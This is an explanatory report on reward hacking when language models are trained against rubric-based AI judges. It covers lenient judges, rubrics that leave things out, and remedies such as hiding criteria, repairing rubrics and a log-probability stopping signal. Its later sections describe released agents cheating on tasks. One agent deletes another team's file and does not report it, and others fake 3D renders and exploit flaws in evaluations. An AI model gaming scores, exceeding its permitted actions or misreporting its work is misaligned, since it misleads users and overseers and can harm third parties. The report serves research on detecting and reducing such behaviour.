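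In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models on the scores of reward models, which learn to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Quality rose with the score at first, but as training continued, quality peaked and fell while the score kept rising. This is Goodhart's law with a delay, so a developer who checks quality early will see a real improvement and may conclude that the score is safe to use.

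### Judges that give credit too easily

A rubric might seem harder to exploit than a single overall rating, since it spells out what a good answer contains. But the judge can misapply it, and it can leave out things that matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. (Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score stands for, or at its expense.)

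One study trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions and another copy on 19,806 science questions. The judge during training was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three much better judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%.

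Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. They then calculated how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| New credit that the whole panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

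By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent improvement was false credit. The share rose partly because real improvements ran out, as the panel's own scores levelled off, and partly because the number of false credits grew. The true rates may be higher than those in the table, because a criterion didn't count as false credit if even one panel judge accepted it.

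A separate test, using HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, supports the panel's results. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models two and four times as large, the share of false credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

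GPT-5.4 then helped to sort 53,447 cases of false credit into three kinds:

- **Partial answers (36%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them, such as the total cost for two suppliers out of three.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge reads something into the answer, such as a renewal date that the memo never gives.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related point in place of the required one, such as a delivery period in place of a notice period.

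The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same. Using a stronger judge therefore makes every kind of mistake less common but eliminates none of them. Rewriting the criteria might help more with partial answers, because a judge can't accept two suppliers out of three if each supplier has its own criterion.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges check for the required content. They took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82% of the cases where it had before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 70%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only general statements and kept the required content, they still gave credit in 93% and 95% of cases, respectively.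 GPT-5.5 may have failed to delete some of the required content, but it would have had to leave a great deal of it to explain these results.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the answer varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it full credit.

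A developer could catch this by running three expensive judges throughout training, but few would want to pay for that. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper check that uses only the model itself. The model first answers questions with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

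A gap close to zero means that the model already writes much as it would if it were shown the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in those scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop training. However, the check relies on the rubric being right and can't detect anything the rubric omits.

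### Rubrics that leave things out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such omissions by having the panel compare answers from the trained and untrained models, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel's three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

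They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, concision by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The decline in overall quality was about twice as large with the weak judge as with the strong one. Even in the best case, the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

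The content of the rubrics suggests why. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was for being correct or for leaving something out. A rubric's author can't foresee every way in which an answer could be wrong or irrelevant. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew much longer and contained more false claims.

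Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by retraining the model with more penalties, so the evidence for it is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, and the study had compared the panel with human experts only on single criteria. Asking the judges to rate concision may have made them harsher on long answers. But the bias towards longer answers that *PRIMEAPE* found in close cases would have favoured the trained model, so the finding that it still lost is fairly convincing.

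### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise, peak and fall as Gao and colleagues. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked each model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per word, so developers are tempted to train with the cheaper one.

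In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. This divergence is stronger evidence than the size of the gap, because a judge that is stricter by a constant amount would produce a gap but wouldn't make one score fall while the other rises. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

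As a remedy, they tested leaving a random part of the rubric out of the score at each training step. If the supplier rubric had ten criteria, the judge's marks on three to five of them wouldn't count, and a different set would be left out next time. A standard opening that satisfies "is well organised" would earn nothing on many steps, while a thorough memo would do well whichever criteria counted. All the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The change requires no extra marking, because the judge marks the whole rubric anyway.

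| Stronger judge's score, 8-billion-parameter model | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about 30% hidden | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine, about 50% hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about 30% hidden | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science, about 50% hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria recovered up to 7 points late in training but hardly changed the best score. With half of the criteria hidden, the science score still fell by 16 points after its peak. Training on the full rubric and stopping at the peak would produce a model about ten points better than hiding half of the criteria and carrying on. Hiding criteria is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop, and a good stopping signal may help more. These results come from single runs, so the smaller differences could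 be due to chance.

Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality. The method also works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria both reward clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. When the researchers grouped similar criteria and hid them together, the stronger judge's scores improved further.

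### Repairing and revising the criteria

Hiding criteria can't help with a fault that no criterion mentions. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such faults before training starts. One AI model deliberately writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. If another model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. A reviewing model then checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

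In one of their examples, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but put it in Asia, and passed because the rubric required only the capital. For the supplier memo, the attacking model might write two pages with correct totals, the renewal clause and a recommendation of the cheapest supplier, but not mention late deliveries. The repaired rubric would include a criterion on punctuality.

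The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote straight from the request and 74.0% for the best rival method. The figure was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects without writing an answer that had them, which suggests that the bad answer itself matters. The team then trained three small models on about 2,000 ordinary chat requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including all those that corrected for length or style. The researchers acknowledge that this is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. They compared finished models, so the results can't show whether quality would still have peaked and fallen with longer training.

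Even a careful attacker may miss weaknesses that a model will find over thousands of rounds, so Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training. After each stage, a model reads some of the latest answers and rewrites an ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The new wording takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. Criteria that the model being trained often fails also gain weight. An answer gets three marks, for containing the required content, supporting it and satisfying the criterion, and the lowest mark counts.

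Revising the rubric with MetaRubric raised the Qwen3-4B model's accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions from 8.8 to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training on a fixed rubric. But Dr. GRPO, a method that changes how training uses the scores but not the rubric, reached 13.3. MetaRubric beat Dr. GRPO with two other models, by less than one point each time. These tests show a clear advantage for revising the rubric over the most basic method, but not over improving the training procedure.

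Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh model on the final version of the rubric, without revising it further. The model scored only 9.0, which represents about 5% of the full method's gain. On a test with dental X-rays, the final rubric recovered 21% of the gain. Both results were worse than ordinary training. A rubric full of corrections for mistakes a model makes late in training may work poorly for a model that is just starting, though each configuration was run only once.

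Hiding criteria makes tricks less rewarding, repairing the rubric closes foreseeable gaps, and revising it deals with gaps that appear later. A developer could combine these remedies, but they were tested on different tasks and models, so the results don't show which works best.

### From medical questions to office work

Mahmoud et al. and *Rubric Dropout* trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions in a single piece of text. The models didn't open many files, build a spreadsheet or correct a draft. The results therefore can't show whether quality would peak during training for a strong agent that writes supplier memos, or how soon.

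Some features of office work should help. A two-page limit prevents the ever-increasing length that spoiled the science answers. In the five-criterion memo rubric, the page limit and the penalty for invented figures make up 7 of the 19 points (37%), compared with 9% in the medical rubrics. A large developer can also afford better judges than GPT-4o-mini.

Other features could make the problem worse. The judge has to search the whole folder to find an invented reject rate, and judges on RuVerBench did worse with longer material. A strong agent might also discover weaknesses in the judge that a small model never would. Zhu and colleagues built 20,000 office tasks, but they trained their model to imitate a better one, not to raise a score, so their work doesn't settle the question.

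A case from OpenAI shows that reward errors can affect models much larger than those in the experiments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that gave higher scores to text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used their outputs to train new models, and the habit spread. A habit of vaguely reassuring readers about contract terms could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

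### Cheating by released models

Agents can put the score or the stated goal ahead of what their users want even when they aren't being trained. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest rates as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

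*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts three things as cheating: interfering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have counted the task as a success. A supplier agent would cheat in a similar way if it met a cost-reduction target by leaving a supplier's unpaid invoices out of the total.

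The rates for individual models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not differ much from the best model. This uncertainty can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for its public tests itself.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest rate after Opus was 39%, for Muse Spark 1.3. If CheatBench included any OpenAI models, they cheated at least that often, yet OpenAI's models have the four lowest rates on Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have covered different versions of the models. Even so, a company shouldn't read 0.8% as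 the chance that its own agent will cheat on a supplier memo.

Both tests measure released models on set tasks, so they can't show how much of the cheating comes from training on scores. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that his team first noticed such shortcuts on the Remote Labor Index, where agents faked 3D renders. Such fakes are at least what one would expect if developers had rewarded the models for work that looked finished.

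Evidence from everyday use is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. Nobody verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the 6% doesn't measure how often agents cheat. The complaints also leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

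Cheating makes scores less informative even when it does no other harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model that passes a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in it hasn't shown that it can do the task. Human reviewers and AI judges can both miss this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore builds known shortcuts into coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect whether an agent has used one. A company could do the same by adding an old memo to its frozen supplier folder, with a distinctive wrong figure and an instruction not to use the memo. It could then check the log and the new memo for signs that the agent had copied from the old one.
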